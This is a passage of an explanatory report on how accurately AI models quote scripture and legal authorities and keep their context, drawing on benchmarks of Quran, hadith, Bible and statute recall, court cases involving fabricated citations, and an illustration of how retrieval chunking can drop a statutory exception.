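Just over half of the Quran questions give a chapter and verse number and ask for the text. The four options are the correct verse, the most similarly worded verse elsewhere in the Quran, a verse two places away in the same chapter, and a statement that no such verse exists. The last option is correct when the verse number is higher than that of the chapter's last verse, so the test also detects models that choose a text for a verse that doesn't exist. Other questions quote a verse and ask which chapter it comes from, or ask how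 many verses a chapter has.

| Model | Text of a numbered verse | Chapter a verse comes from | Number of verses in a chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.1% | 99.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.4% | 92.0% | 81.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93.0% | 96.0% | 99.1% |
| GPT-4o | 72.5% | 71.1% | 62.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41.5% | 78.5% | 99.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 39.3% | 48.5% | 42.1% |

DeepSeek V3.2 usually identified the chapter a verse came from, but it matched fewer than half of the verse numbers to the right text. Someone who asked it for a verse by number could easily have been given the wrong one.

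As Abdelaal and colleagues point out, choosing from four options tests only recognition. Even a score of 99% therefore does not show that a model can write out a verse without mistakes. The correct option is also never longer than ten words, so the test can't show whether a model knows the end of a long verse, which may contain an exception.

The best-known figures for the Bible come from Bobby Gruenewald, the head of the Bible app YouVersion. He estimates that the best models misquote it at least 15% of the time (Israel365 News, *YouVersion CEO*) and the worst up to 60% of the time (Premier Christian News, *YouVersion CEO warns AI misquotes scripture up to 60% of the time*). These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing which models and passages YouVersion tried and what it counted as a misquotation. For example, a model that mixes two of the dozens of English translations misquotes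 both, often without changing the meaning.

Exact recall also says nothing about context. An assistant could recite Exodus 21:20 perfectly and still mislead by stopping before verse 21.

### Real verses cited for the wrong claim

In *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?*, Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues (2025) tested how assistants use verses in their own writing. They asked three assistants to write an essay for each of 50 titles taken from blogs by Islamic scholars. The assistants were ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, and two that serve Muslim users: Ansari AI, which searches the Quran and hadith, and Fanar, a model from Qatar. OpenAI's o3 then looked up the references and scored each essay from 1 to 5.

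ChatGPT averaged 3.38 for its use of sources, Ansari AI 3.32 and Fanar 1.82. Ansari AI's search gave it no visible advantage over ChatGPT. The comparison is rough because an OpenAI model marked another OpenAI model's answers and only one person reviewed the marks.

One of Fanar's essays cited Quran 2:282 to support the claim that men and women have equal capacity to testify. The verse is about recording debts and calls for two male witnesses or, if two men are not available, one man and two women, so the citation does not support the claim. Some modern interpreters argue that the verse applies only to debts and sets no general rule about women's testimony, but a writer who relies on that reading has to explain it, because the verse's wording seems to contradict the claim.

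The essay's link for 2:282 led to a different verse, 65:2, which concerns divorce and calls for two just witnesses when a couple separates or reunites. The checking program correctly found that neither verse established the essay's claim, but it omitted the witness requirement and labeled 65:2 unrelated to testimony because the verse concerns divorce.

The same program caught two errors in other citations:

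- An essay quoted "There is no compulsion in religion" and gave the reference as 2:62. The words are from 2:256, so a reader can correct the number and find the verse.
- An essay gave "To you your religion, to me mine" as the text of 29:46. That verse actually tells Muslims to argue with Jews and Christians only in the best way. The quoted words resemble 109:6.

The second error is worse because it replaces the content of one verse with that of another, so someone who wanted to know what 29:46 teaches about debate would not find out.

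An earlier project had more encouraging results. *Testing AI as a Rational Theologian* (Trepczyński, 2025) reports that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 interpreted Bible passages correctly and presented their context. The difference may be partly due to the task. A request to interpret a passage prompts the model to discuss its context, whereas in a general essay the model already has a claim and adds a verse to support it.

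*When AI Is Your Pastor* (Chao, 2026) tried to count how often AI models misuse the verses they cite. Its benchmark of Christian guidance, FMG-Bench, has 120 scenarios and 21 failure labels, including "verse context misuse" for answers that cite a real verse but seriously distort its meaning or context. Three AI models judged 8,792 responses from 14 models, and a label counted if at least two judges chose it. Verse context misuse was not among the most common failures.

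Chao then had GPT-5.4 play five reviewers, among them a Southern Baptist pastor, a Catholic theologian and an Orthodox priest. In 1,680 of the responses, this simulated panel found 117 cases of verse misuse that the judges had missed, or about one response in fourteen, so the estimate depends heavily on who is judging. Neither count is reliable yet, because human reviewers had not checked them and the simulated clergy may have labelled some disputed interpretations as misuse.

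### Context from outside the verse

The verse after a quotation is easy to find, but religious traditions also rely on context that isn't near the quoted words. Islamic scholarship has technical terms for several kinds of such context.

*Occasions of revelation* are the events that prompted particular verses. Quran 2:158 says that a pilgrim who walks between the hills of Safa and Marwa in Mecca incurs no blame. Read alone, the verse makes the walk sound optional. According to early reports, it reassured Muslims who had hesitated to make the walk because of its links with idol worship. Most Sunni jurists require the walk as part of the pilgrimage, so an assistant that told a pilgrim it was optional, based on this verse alone, would give bad advice.

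*Abrogation* is the doctrine that a later revelation can replace the rule in an earlier one. Quran 4:43 tells believers not to pray while drunk, which seems to allow drinking at other times. Verse 5:90 tells them to avoid wine altogether, and Muslim scholars generally hold that it came later and ended that allowance. The Quran's chapters are not in chronological order, so a reader can't work out the sequence from the text alone. Scholars also disagree about how many verses have been abrogated. An assistant that leaves out abrogation may present an old rule as current. If it calls a verse abrogated without qualification, it may be taking a side in a scholarly dispute.

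Judaism also relies on *commentary*, the body of explanation that scholars have built up around a text. The rabbis of the Talmud, the central collection of Jewish law and debate, read "eye for eye" in Exodus 21:24 as requiring payment for the injury. Quoting the verse is enough to answer a question about what it says, but an answer about what Jewish law requires would be materially incomplete without the Talmud.

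Haque and Islam (2026) found in *Hadith computational science in the age of large language models* that few programs for studying hadith deal with commentary or with the occasion on which the Prophet said something. Most split reports into parts, identify the people who passed them on, classify them or search for them. The review covers representative studies rather than all of them, so it may have missed some work. Research on the Quran is further along, and some projects already connect verses with commentary.

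Haque and Islam want future systems to distinguish between the report, the commentator's paraphrase, the legal conclusion drawn from it and the limits a school of law puts on that conclusion. Otherwise, an assistant could easily credit the Prophet with a later jurist's opinion.

A quoted hadith also needs a grade, because Muslim scholars rate hadith from authentic to fabricated and give weak ones much less authority. In Abdelaal and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Flash graded 82.9% of hadith correctly and DeepSeek V3.2 graded 40.9% correctly. The test used lines of Arabic poetry as its "fabricated" hadith, so real fabrications would probably be harder to spot.

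Assistants answer much more accurately when they are given the relevant text. *A Multi-Task, Multi-Discipline Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues, 2026) presents IslamicTurathBench, a set of 3,465 questions drawn from 35 works of Islamic scholarship. It includes multiple-choice questions, questions about a supplied passage, and open questions to answer from memory. The ten systems tested averaged 84% with a passage and 57% from memory. GPT-5.1 scored 94% with a passage and 68% from memory.

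A researcher had chosen these passages to be complete in themselves, so they contained what the model needed, but the experts later had to adjust the boundaries of three of them to support the answers properly. The test shows that models can use context someone else has selected, but not that they would detect a passage that stopped too early.

Three professors of Islamic studies answered 148 of the questions without consulting other sources. They averaged 75% from memory, ahead of GPT-5.1 (67%) and just behind Gemini 3 Pro (77%). When given a passage, they scored 63%, while both models scored more than 90%. Professors are unlikely to understand these texts better without seeing them, so the scores may partly measure something besides understanding, such as whether an answer lists every detail.

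### Schools of law and admitting ignorance

Sunni Islam's four main schools of law sometimes give different rulings on the same question. One of the essays that Mushtaq and colleagues checked described the animal sacrifice at the festival of Eid al-Adha as recommended but not obligatory. Most scholars agree, but the Hanafi school considers it obligatory. The checking program marked the statement as incomplete rather than false, though the omission would give a Hanafi reader the wrong answer about whether the sacrifice is required.

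Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025), in *Sacred or Synthetic?*, tested whether models can give the ruling of a named school of Islamic law. They wrote 120 questions in Arabic and English, each with a separate answer for every school. One question is whether Muslims may hold a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. All four schools accept that the Prophet prayed this way for Najashi, a king of Abyssinia, but they disagree about whether this set a rule. The Hanafi and Maliki schools regard it as a special privilege of the Prophet, so they do not prescribe the prayer for others. The Shafi'i and Hanbali schools reply that calling it a privilege requires evidence.

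GPT-4o did best, but only 46% of its English answers and 28% of its Arabic ones were fully correct. About 17% of its English answers were completely wrong, and the rest were partly correct. In English, it was right more often about the Hanafi school (56%) than the Maliki (37%), perhaps because more Hanafi material is online.

Some of those partly correct answers may have been better than they look, because the scoring could lower an answer's mark for adding relevant information that the question had not asked for, including context that a careful reader would want.

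Atif and colleagues also tested models on 48 questions in each language after telling them to say "I don't know" if they had the slightest doubt and warning them that they would go to jail for a mistake. In Arabic, Gemini 2.0 Flash declined to answer 90% of the time and was wrong only 1% of the time, but it answered only about 9% of the questions correctly. In English, it declined just 20% of the time and got about 40% wrong. GPT-4o never declined in English and got about 45% wrong.

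These models are old, but newer ones are still overconfident. On Gaben and colleagues' memory questions, GPT-5.1's stated confidence averaged about 25 percentage points above its score. A model's stated confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether it describes a school's position correctly.

Most people who ask about Islamic law probably don't name a school. Abdelaal and colleagues tested how models answer in that case, using 800 questions with four correct options, one for each school. For example, Shafi'i scholars consider group prayer a communal duty, Hanbali scholars consider it an individual duty, and Maliki scholars only recommend it. Gemini 3 Flash chose each school's answer about equally often, while GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer 35.6% of the time.

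The published figures on these preferences seem inconsistent. Across 800 questions, 35.6% would be far above what chance could produce, yet the paper reports that only Claude Opus 4.5's preference is statistically significant after correcting for the number of models. The format also forced models to pick one school, whereas in a written answer they could have explained that the schools differ.

The benchmark leaves out Shia law. Abdelaal and colleagues say another benchmark, IslamicLegalBench, covers seven schools with 718 items. According to Chao, it also tests whether models accept false premises, which matters when someone asks for a ruling that a school never made.

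### Christian tests and their standpoints

The Christian tests mostly ask whether an answer suits a believer, so their results depend on whose beliefs set the standard.

Chao's FMG-Bench has an openly Protestant design. It divides doctrine into essentials, such as the resurrection; matters churches disagree on, such as baptism; and lesser questions, such as the end times. An answer that treats the resurrection as possibly metaphorical cannot score above 49 out of 100, however well it explains the text. Catholics and Orthodox Christians would not accept that the sacraments are secondary, so the benchmark adjusts its criteria for questions from those traditions.

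It also has a fourth category for personal crises. In one scenario, a spouse cites the church's teaching on submission as a reason to stay in an unsafe situation, and the user asks what the Bible says. An answer that quoted only Ephesians 5:22, which tells wives to submit to their husbands, would omit 5:25, which tells husbands to love their wives as Christ loved the church. The user also needs to hear about getting help, which neither verse covers. When Chao gave the models instructions that covered such cases, their average score for recommending outside help rose from 85.9 to 96.7.

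Kurlberg, Schwáb and colleagues (2026) examined four AI Bible apps in *AI, Bible Apps and Theological Bias*, a smaller pilot study backed by the Bible Society, a British charity that promotes the Bible. Christian Today's *Concerns raised over theological bias in AI Bible chatbots* names five chatbots, including ChatGPT. The researchers chose questions on which Christians may disagree, according to *AI, Bible Apps and Hermeneutics* by CCCT, the Cambridge centre that helped to produce the study.

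The researchers asked only six questions, three of them about specific passages. According to Church Times, the grading criteria included attention to the author's intent and the use of other parts of scripture to interpret a passage. This comes closer to testing context than most benchmarks do. The researchers also disguised their location to see whether the answers varied by country.

They found that the chatbots leaned towards conservative evangelical readings and often presented one approach as definitive, with little mention of historical or sacramental ones, so a reader might not learn that other churches understand the passage differently. Six questions are too few to show how often this happens. The Bible Society also has an interest in the subject because it is developing its own AI Bible tool.

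The Gospel Coalition, an American evangelical network, complained of nearly the opposite problem. For its *AI Christian Benchmark*, seven scholars graded seven assistants on common questions such as "Who is Jesus?" and "Is the Bible reliable?" A score of 65 or more meant that an answer broadly agreed with the Nicene Creed, a 4th-century statement of belief that most churches accept. A score of 80 or more meant that it also reflected the network's own founding documents and other Protestant creeds, so an excellent summary of Catholic teaching could score below 80.

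DeepSeek R1 came first and Meta's Llama last. The Gospel Coalition objected to answers that gave Christian, Muslim, Jewish and secular views roughly equal space. Asked whether Jesus rose from the dead, Llama replied that there was "limited empirical evidence to support or refute the resurrection". It is unclear from the question whether the user wanted to know what the New Testament reports, in which case this is a poor answer, or what historians can establish, in which case it is relevant.

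The ratings also leave room for judgment. The Gospel Coalition counted three assistants that led readers away from Christianity and two that gave all sides. Slides about the same ratings in the G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI Christian Benchmark* (2026) list two in the first group and three in the second.

The network's explanation for the differences is weaker than its grading. Because some assistants kept opening their answers with the same sentences, it concluded that their developers had added those sentences on purpose. But a model can learn a stock opening in training without anyone deliberately adding it.

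One study found too much evangelical theology and the other too little, perhaps because they tested some different products. But both tested ChatGPT. The Gospel Coalition found that it hedged, while the Bible Society's researchers were struck by its piety, including answers that began "Ah, the Bible!" ChatGPT's tone may have depended on the version, the wording of the question or earlier parts of the conversation.

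A group of American universities has begun to test how AI models treat several faiths. Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* says the aim is for models to treat different religions fairly and accurately. The group includes Yeshiva University, which is Jewish, and Baylor, Brigham Young and Notre Dame, which are Christian. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports that, in the group's first results, models mentioned religion less often than people expect when answering questions about subjects such as grief, marriage and addiction. This measure does not test quotation, so a model could do well on it by mentioning religion when people expect it, even if it quoted every verse out of context.

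### Is there a neutral context?

Some critics argue that an assistant cannot add context neutrally, because choosing the context is itself interpretation. Rees Green, in *Chatbots have ‘evangelical’ bias, says Bible Society*, quotes the researchers as saying that "there is no neutral theology or biblical interpretation". Christianity Today argues that older tools such as concordances and cross-references also involve theological judgments. Its example is the "curse of Ham", which defenders of slavery used to justify it.

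Interpreters can disagree even about where one word ends and the next begins. A sentence in the Chandogya Upanishad, a Hindu scripture, is usually read as *tat tvam asi*, "you are that". The philosopher Shankara took it to mean that the self and the ultimate reality are one. Madhva, who believed that they are separate, divided the same Sanskrit sounds as *atat tvam asi*, "you are not that". An assistant that quotes either version without comment adopts one school's reading.

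The Gospel Coalition proposes that assistants answer from within the tradition a question seems to come from, say so, and ask whether the user wanted another perspective. This would work well for "What do Hanafis say about the Eid sacrifice?" It is harder to apply to "Who is Jesus?", which a Muslim might ask as readily as a Christian. The assistant would do better there to say early that the answer differs between religions, and then give each view briefly.

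Chao's results offer some support for naming the tradition. On questions about a particular church's teaching, models averaged 90.1 with general guidance and 91.2 when the instructions also stated the user's tradition or preferences. The gain is small, and AI judges did the scoring. Asking models to compare perspectives was riskier, because an answer that lists more traditions has more chances to misrepresent one. The most common failure there was crediting a council, theologian or church with a position they had not held, which happened in 54 of 2,198 responses.

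Naming the tradition makes an answer easier to check. A reader can look up what Hanafi jurists say about the Eid sacrifice, but someone told only that "Islam recommends the sacrifice" may not know that jurists disagree about it. The answer can still be wrong, as when GPT-4o got most rulings at least partly wrong for a school it had been told to follow.

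## Do assistants report statutes and court decisions correctly?

A tenant in Germany who receives notice to leave can object on grounds of hardship, and might ask an assistant whether an email is enough. The answer should rest on what lawyers call an authority, a statute or court decision cited to support a claim. An assistant can cite a section that does not exist, a real section about something else, or the right section, 574b of the Civil Code, in outdated wording. The objection needed a handwritten signature until 1 January 2025, when an email became enough. Outdated wording is the hardest of these errors to catch because it was once the law. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026), a study of how models handle amended statutes, gives this example.

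### Authorities that do not exist

In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) tested whether models can name court decisions from memory. They used AI models to turn 1,000 recent US court opinions into about 24,000 questions. In one question, a New Jersey lawyer's client was a passenger in a car that police searched without a warrant, and the lawyer wants cases showing that the search violated the client's rights. The correct answer is the list of decisions the court cited in the original case. The 21 models could not search, so the results are weak evidence about legal products that have a database of cases.

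A US citation identifies a decision by volume, series of law reports and page, as in 466 U.S. 668, and the models had to get all three right. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had an F1 score of 6.8 out of 100. It did no better when it was given a few of the citations and asked for the rest.

In these scores, a real and relevant decision counts as wrong if the court did not cite it, so the models did not necessarily invent more than 90% of their citations. Two good lawyers would probably produce different lists. Chen and colleagues also limited each answer to 400 tokens, or about 300 words, while some of the courts' lists contain more than a dozen decisions.

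The study gives better evidence that models guess. GPT-5-mini named a specific case or citation in 89% of its answers that scored 40 or less, and the other 20 models did so in more than 94% of theirs. The instructions encouraged this by telling the models to act as legal research experts and list the citations directly.

In a separate test, Chen and colleagues told three small open models not to guess when uncertain. The share of poor answers that still named an authority fell from 100% to 63% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 90% to 70% for Qwen3-14B, but only to 98% for Mistral-7B. The models gave fewer wrong citations, but none got noticeably more right.

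Chen and colleagues also tested whether models could identify a case from an anonymous description of it. Naming a wrong case earned two marks out of five, or 40 points out of 100, and 18 of the 21 models scored between 34 and 44, about what a model would get by naming a wrong case every time. These scores are therefore weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that models have a partial ability to do this. GPT-5-mini did better, with 74. But a model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 53, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the model that marked the answers may have accepted some wrong ones.

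### Errors that reached the courts

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a public database of court cases involving false material from AI. It listed 2,203 cases on 19 October 2026 (Demir, 2026, *Commit or Abstain?*) and 2,334 by 23 November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database, does not cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court. It includes some decisions in which Charlotin found that AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Nobody knows how many filings used AI without such an error, so the database can't show how often AI causes one. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered".

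Charlotin's quarterly counts fell from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He largely credits better models and tools, but some of the fall may be due to delays in adding cases. Demir's October figure included 1,264 cases from 2026, but by late November the first three quarters alone came to 1,273, so Charlotin was evidently still adding earlier cases.

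Demir doubts that newer models have solved the problem, and cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson. The rate of false citations did not consistently decline, and GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best GPT-4o version of mid-2024. Both accounts could be right, because lawyers may be checking more carefully or using assistants that search before they answer.

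Searching does not always prevent the error. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior English prosecutor who cited a case that does not exist. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list for the United Kingdom, which reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

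### Real authorities that do not support the claim

In 933 (42%) of the 2,203 matters that Demir counted, someone had cited a real authority for a claim it does not support. The true share may be higher, because these errors are harder to notice than invented cases. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found that fabricated citations were the most common type up to mid-December 2025, and that misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent.

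In Leiske v. Kidd, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the plaintiffs' lawyer used an AI search tool to help draft and condense arguments. In January 2026 the defendants told the court that his brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. He filed a corrected version the next day. Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

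The new version had no misquotations, but it still cited real decisions for claims they did not support. The lawyer's clients won the fee dispute, but the judge ordered him to pay $2,500. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. He had given the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, measured how often models make this kind of error. With students and legal experts, they prepared 1,042 questions and put them to 15 models without web access. For 350 of the written-answer questions, they had GPT-5.4 classify every numbered legal provision the models cited.

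Of 5,140 citations, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% pointed to a real provision that did not support the claim, and 1.6% pointed to a provision that does not exist. Across models, the share of correct citations ranged from 23.1% for Nvidia's Nemotron 49B to 90.3% for GPT-5.4. Checking only whether each provision existed would have caught fewer than 4% of the bad citations.

The way statutes are numbered probably explains why the models invented so few. Colombia's Commercial Code has more than 1,300 articles, so a model that guesses an article number will usually pick one that exists. A guessed volume and page for a US court decision is much less likely to match the start of a real case.

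Manrique and colleagues checked GPT-5.4's verdicts against those of a legal expert and two students, who assessed 323 of the same answers without seeing its verdicts or the names of the models that wrote them. Among answers that cited a provision, the reviewers agreed with GPT-5.4 91% of the time on whether the answer contained a wrong or invented citation. GPT-5.4 never flagged an answer in which the reviewers found no such citation, so all the disagreements must have been over answers with bad citations that it missed. The true share of correct citations may therefore be a little below 53.2%.

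GPT-5.4's score of 90.3% is less certain because it was judging its own answers. Relative to human ratings, it rated the overall quality of its own answers lower than that of most others. But if it gets an article number wrong in an answer, it could approve the same mistake as the judge, and the comparison of overall ratings would not reveal that.

Its quality ratings were also generally too strict. It rated 8.8% of the answers useful to a practising lawyer, compared with 41.8% for the human team. The finding about citations is more reliable than any claim about the answers' overall quality.

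The models did worst on questions that need one exact fact. One question asked which article sets out the requirements for becoming a conciliator, a person who helps to settle disputes. The answer is article 28 of Law 2220 of 2022, and the models averaged 0.09 out of 1. They averaged 0.24 on questions about which judge or court had decided a case, and 0.42 on questions about legal exceptions. They can apparently state many exceptions when asked, but the test does not show whether they would mention one to a reader who didn't know it existed.

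Across 11,055 written answers, how directly an answer addressed the question had almost no correlation with how correct it was (0.08). Asking several assistants also gives little protection against errors. On the multiple-choice questions, models that got an answer wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone.

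Commercial legal research tools use retrieval, which ought to reduce such errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that these tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. The tools included Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, and vendors had marketed some of the tools as free of hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues preregistered the test, recording their plan before they collected results so that they could not choose a favourable method afterwards.

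That range is out of date, because the companies have had time to change both the models and the search. Errors linked to these tools still reach the courts. Demir describes Mercante v. Tarzia, in which a federal court in New York reviewed filings in October 2026. Their author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. One case can't show whether the error rate has gone up or down.

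### When something else in the decision passes for the ruling

A court decision is easier to misreport than a statute because much of its text is not the ruling. Judges usually describe what each side argued and what the lower courts decided before giving their own conclusion. An assistant can quote one of these descriptions accurately but wrongly present it as the law.

In one case that Chen and colleagues summarize, for example, Ronald and Barbara Bohlen had leased about 500 acres in Ohio to an oil and gas company. They argued that the lease had ended because the company failed to pay a minimum annual rent. The trial court ruled for them, but the court of appeals reversed, and in 2017 the Ohio Supreme Court agreed with the court of appeals. The lease did have a clause that ended it over a missed payment, but the clause covered a different payment.

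Someone might ask an assistant whether missing the minimum rent ended this lease. The Supreme Court held that it did not, but its decision also includes the Bohlens' argument that it did and reports that the trial court accepted that argument. The outcome is easy to misread too. The Supreme Court "affirmed" an appeals court's ruling against the Bohlens, and a model that thought it had affirmed the trial court's ruling would conclude that they had won.

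A *dissent*, in which a judge explains why they disagree with the majority, carries a similar risk because courts generally publish it together with the majority's opinion. An answer that quoted Justice Curtis's dissent in Dred Scott as the court's view would report the opposite of what the court decided. The case name and the quotation would both be accurate, so the reader would have to check which judge wrote the passage to notice the error.

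A passing remark, or *obiter dictum*, is harder to recognize. It is a statement the court did not have to make to decide the case. Suppose the Ohio judges had added that a lease with a notice requirement might be treated differently. A later court could find that remark persuasive but would not have to follow it. Because the remark would appear in the majority opinion, a reader could confirm its wording and its source and still mistake it for a binding rule. To tell the difference, the reader has to know what question the court was deciding.

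Demir's experiment tests a related skill, identifying the *holding* of an earlier case (the legal conclusion that decided it). It uses CaseHOLD, a set of excerpts from US opinions that cite earlier cases. Judges often add a short note of the holding to such a citation. The excerpts leave out this note, and the model has to choose the right one from five. Among six ordinary language models, accuracy ranged from 67.4% for GPT-4o-mini to 88.2% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

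Demir then replaced the correct holding with a similarly worded one from another case in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, and added the option "none". The models still picked a holding instead of "none" in 38% to 86% of those questions. In one excerpt, a court declined to give a losing party a remedy that looked better in hindsight. All six models chose a holding from a different case, about a remedy that someone had failed to pursue in time.

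Demir used mostly cheaper models on their lowest reasoning settings, so the best assistants would probably do better. The excerpts were also short, and a model with the full text of the earlier decision could look for the holding instead of choosing the most likely wording.

### Law that has changed

Prior and colleagues tested models on 312 questions about German statutes, all of them written so that the old and new versions of a law lead to different answers. There were three types:

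- **Recent amendments (115 questions).** The law changed after the model's training data ended, as in the question about the tenant's email.
- **Older events (113 questions).** The old version applies because of when the events happened. In March 2017 a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver, although a judge is available to decide. This was unlawful at the time, but an amendment that took effect that August would have allowed it.
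- **Several provisions (84 questions).** The answer combines several sections, at least one of them in an old version. An auditor's negligence in March 2020 costs a company €1.2 million. The company can recover only €1 million, although the current limit of €1.5 million would cover the whole loss.

The models answered from memory, with web search, and with a retrieval system that filters the law by date. The system takes the date of the events from the question and discards every version of a section that was not in force then. It searches the remaining versions for text similar to the question and gives the model the full sections. A variant in which the model picks sections from the statute's table of contents worked about as well.

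| Questions | Model | From memory | Web search | Filtered by date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent amendments | ChatGPT-5.1 | 40.0% | 47.0% | 83.5% |
| Recent amendments | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24.3% | 63.5% | 87.0% |
| Older events | ChatGPT-5.2 | 49.6% | 46.9% | 72.6% |
| Older events | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.4% | 63.7% | 78.8% |
| Older events | DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 39.8% | 50.4% |
| Several provisions | ChatGPT-5.2 | 42.9% | 39.3% | 57.1% |
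| Several provisions | Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.2% | 64.3% | 73.8% |
| Several provisions | DeepSeek V3.2 | 27.4% | 29.8% | 39.3% |

The percentages count answers that reached the correct conclusion. They overstate the models' ability because many of the questions are yes-or-no, so a model can be right by luck. ChatGPT-5.1 got 40% of the conclusions about recent amendments right from memory, but none of those answers had fully correct reasoning. With the date filter, about half did.

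The figures for answers from memory are unfair to Claude Opus 4.5 in one respect. Prior and colleagues told the models to rely only on the legal texts provided and to say when these were insufficient, but provided no texts in this part of the test, so declining to answer was reasonable. Claude Opus 4.5 declined 25 of the 113 questions about older events and was right on about 45% of those it answered. ChatGPT-5.2 declined only one.

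Web search helped Claude much more than it helped the other models, but it was less reliable for older law. On questions that depend on an earlier version of a law, answers with web search scored 0.20 to 0.24 points higher, out of 1, for events after October 2014 than for earlier ones. Without web search, the gap was small. Search engines probably favour current pages, so a search for the law as it stood in 2008 may return today's version.

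The date filter seems to account for much of the improvement. When Prior and colleagues removed it for some of the questions, accuracy dropped substantially, though they give no figure. The rest of the system had an easier task than a general legal assistant would, because it searched only six statutes. By comparison, the German exam cases that Zubaer and colleagues used needed 52 provisions on average.

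One AI model wrote the questions and another scored the answers. Two senior law students and a lawyer reviewed the 697 generated questions and accepted only 312. A legal expert also scored 192 of the answers, and the expert's scores correlated closely with the model's (0.85). The two sets of scores agreed least on whether an answer had cited the right provisions.

The filter needs a collection of past versions of the law and a date in the question, and an assistant may lack one or both. Germany has no official database of past versions that a program can read, so Prior and colleagues used a private website. Someone who asks whether the police could order a blood sample, without mentioning that it happened in March 2017, will probably get the current rule, so the assistant would have to ask when it happened.

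Court decisions can also go out of date, when a later court overrules them. The old decision usually stays in the law reports with its wording unchanged, so reading it in full would not show that it was overruled. Prior and colleagues cite research on US cases in which models became less accurate as the time between a decision and its overruling increased. To catch overruled decisions, an assistant has to search for later decisions that mention them, as well as filter by date.

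## Why does context get lost, and what keeps it in?

An assistant that uses retrieval cuts documents into chunks, ranks the chunks by their similarity to the question, and passes the top few to a model, which writes the answer. Context can get lost at any of these steps, and fixing one step may not help with the others. For example, a date filter can keep a superseded rule out of an answer, but the model may still receive the current rule without its exception.

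### One question, step by step

Suppose an employment statute is 7,400 tokens long. (A token is a unit of text that a model processes, about three-quarters of an English word.) Section 4, at token 1,200, entitles workers to overtime pay. Another section, at token 6,200, excludes harvest workers from section 4. If someone asks an assistant whether every worker is entitled to overtime, the correct answer is no.

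The system cuts the statute into 900-token chunks, each repeating the last 160 tokens of the one before. A new chunk starts every 740 tokens, and the statute fills ten chunks. Only chunk 2 (tokens 741 to 1,640) contains the rule, and only chunk 9 (tokens 5,921 to 6,820) contains the exception. The overlap helps when a boundary falls in the middle of a sentence, but it can't put provisions that are 5,000 tokens apart in the same chunk.

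A program called an embedding model then turns the question and each chunk into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Texts about similar things should get similar vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · c) / (|q| × |c|)

Here q is the question's vector, c is the chunk's vector, and q · c is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. Dividing by their lengths makes the score depend only on the angle between the vectors. The score is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Many systems combine this score with a keyword search.

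Both methods score each chunk separately. Chunk 2 discusses overtime, so it will probably rank near the top. The exception doesn't use the word "overtime" and is one line in a chunk that may be mostly about inspections and fines. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), a paper on legal retrieval, adds that similarity between two passages is the same in both directions, but legal dependence is not. An item in a list gets its legal meaning from the clause that introduces the list, and a similarity score does not record that.

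Article V of the US Constitution, for example, protected the 1808 clause from early amendment. It identifies the clause only by number and does not mention slaves or importation, so a search for passages about the slave trade could easily miss it.

Suppose the system passes on three of the ten chunks, and chunk 2 is one of them. If the other two were picked at random from the remaining nine, the exception would be included 2 times in 9, or 22% of the time. If the system passed on eight chunks instead, that would rise to 7 times in 9, or 78%. Actual rankings are not random, and an exception with different vocabulary from the question could be included less often than these figures suggest.

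A model that receives the rule without the exception will probably answer yes, with an accurate quotation and a correct section number. Even if the model receives the exception in chunk 9, it can still leave it out when it shortens its answer.

### How often retrieval loses the context

*Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (Hiray, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested a system with the same chunk size and overlap on real credit card agreements. One agreement sets the minimum payment at 2% of the balance or $15, whichever is greater, plus anything overdue or over the limit. The next sentence says that if the balance is below $15, the payment is the whole balance. A customer who owes $10, with nothing overdue, must pay $10, but someone who read only the first sentence would get $15.

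The researchers put 140 questions to GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, once with the full agreement and once with eight retrieved chunks. With the full text, 75.5% of answers were within 0.2% of the correct figure, compared with 72.9% with retrieval. With a 5% margin, the scores were 85.5% and 80.1%.

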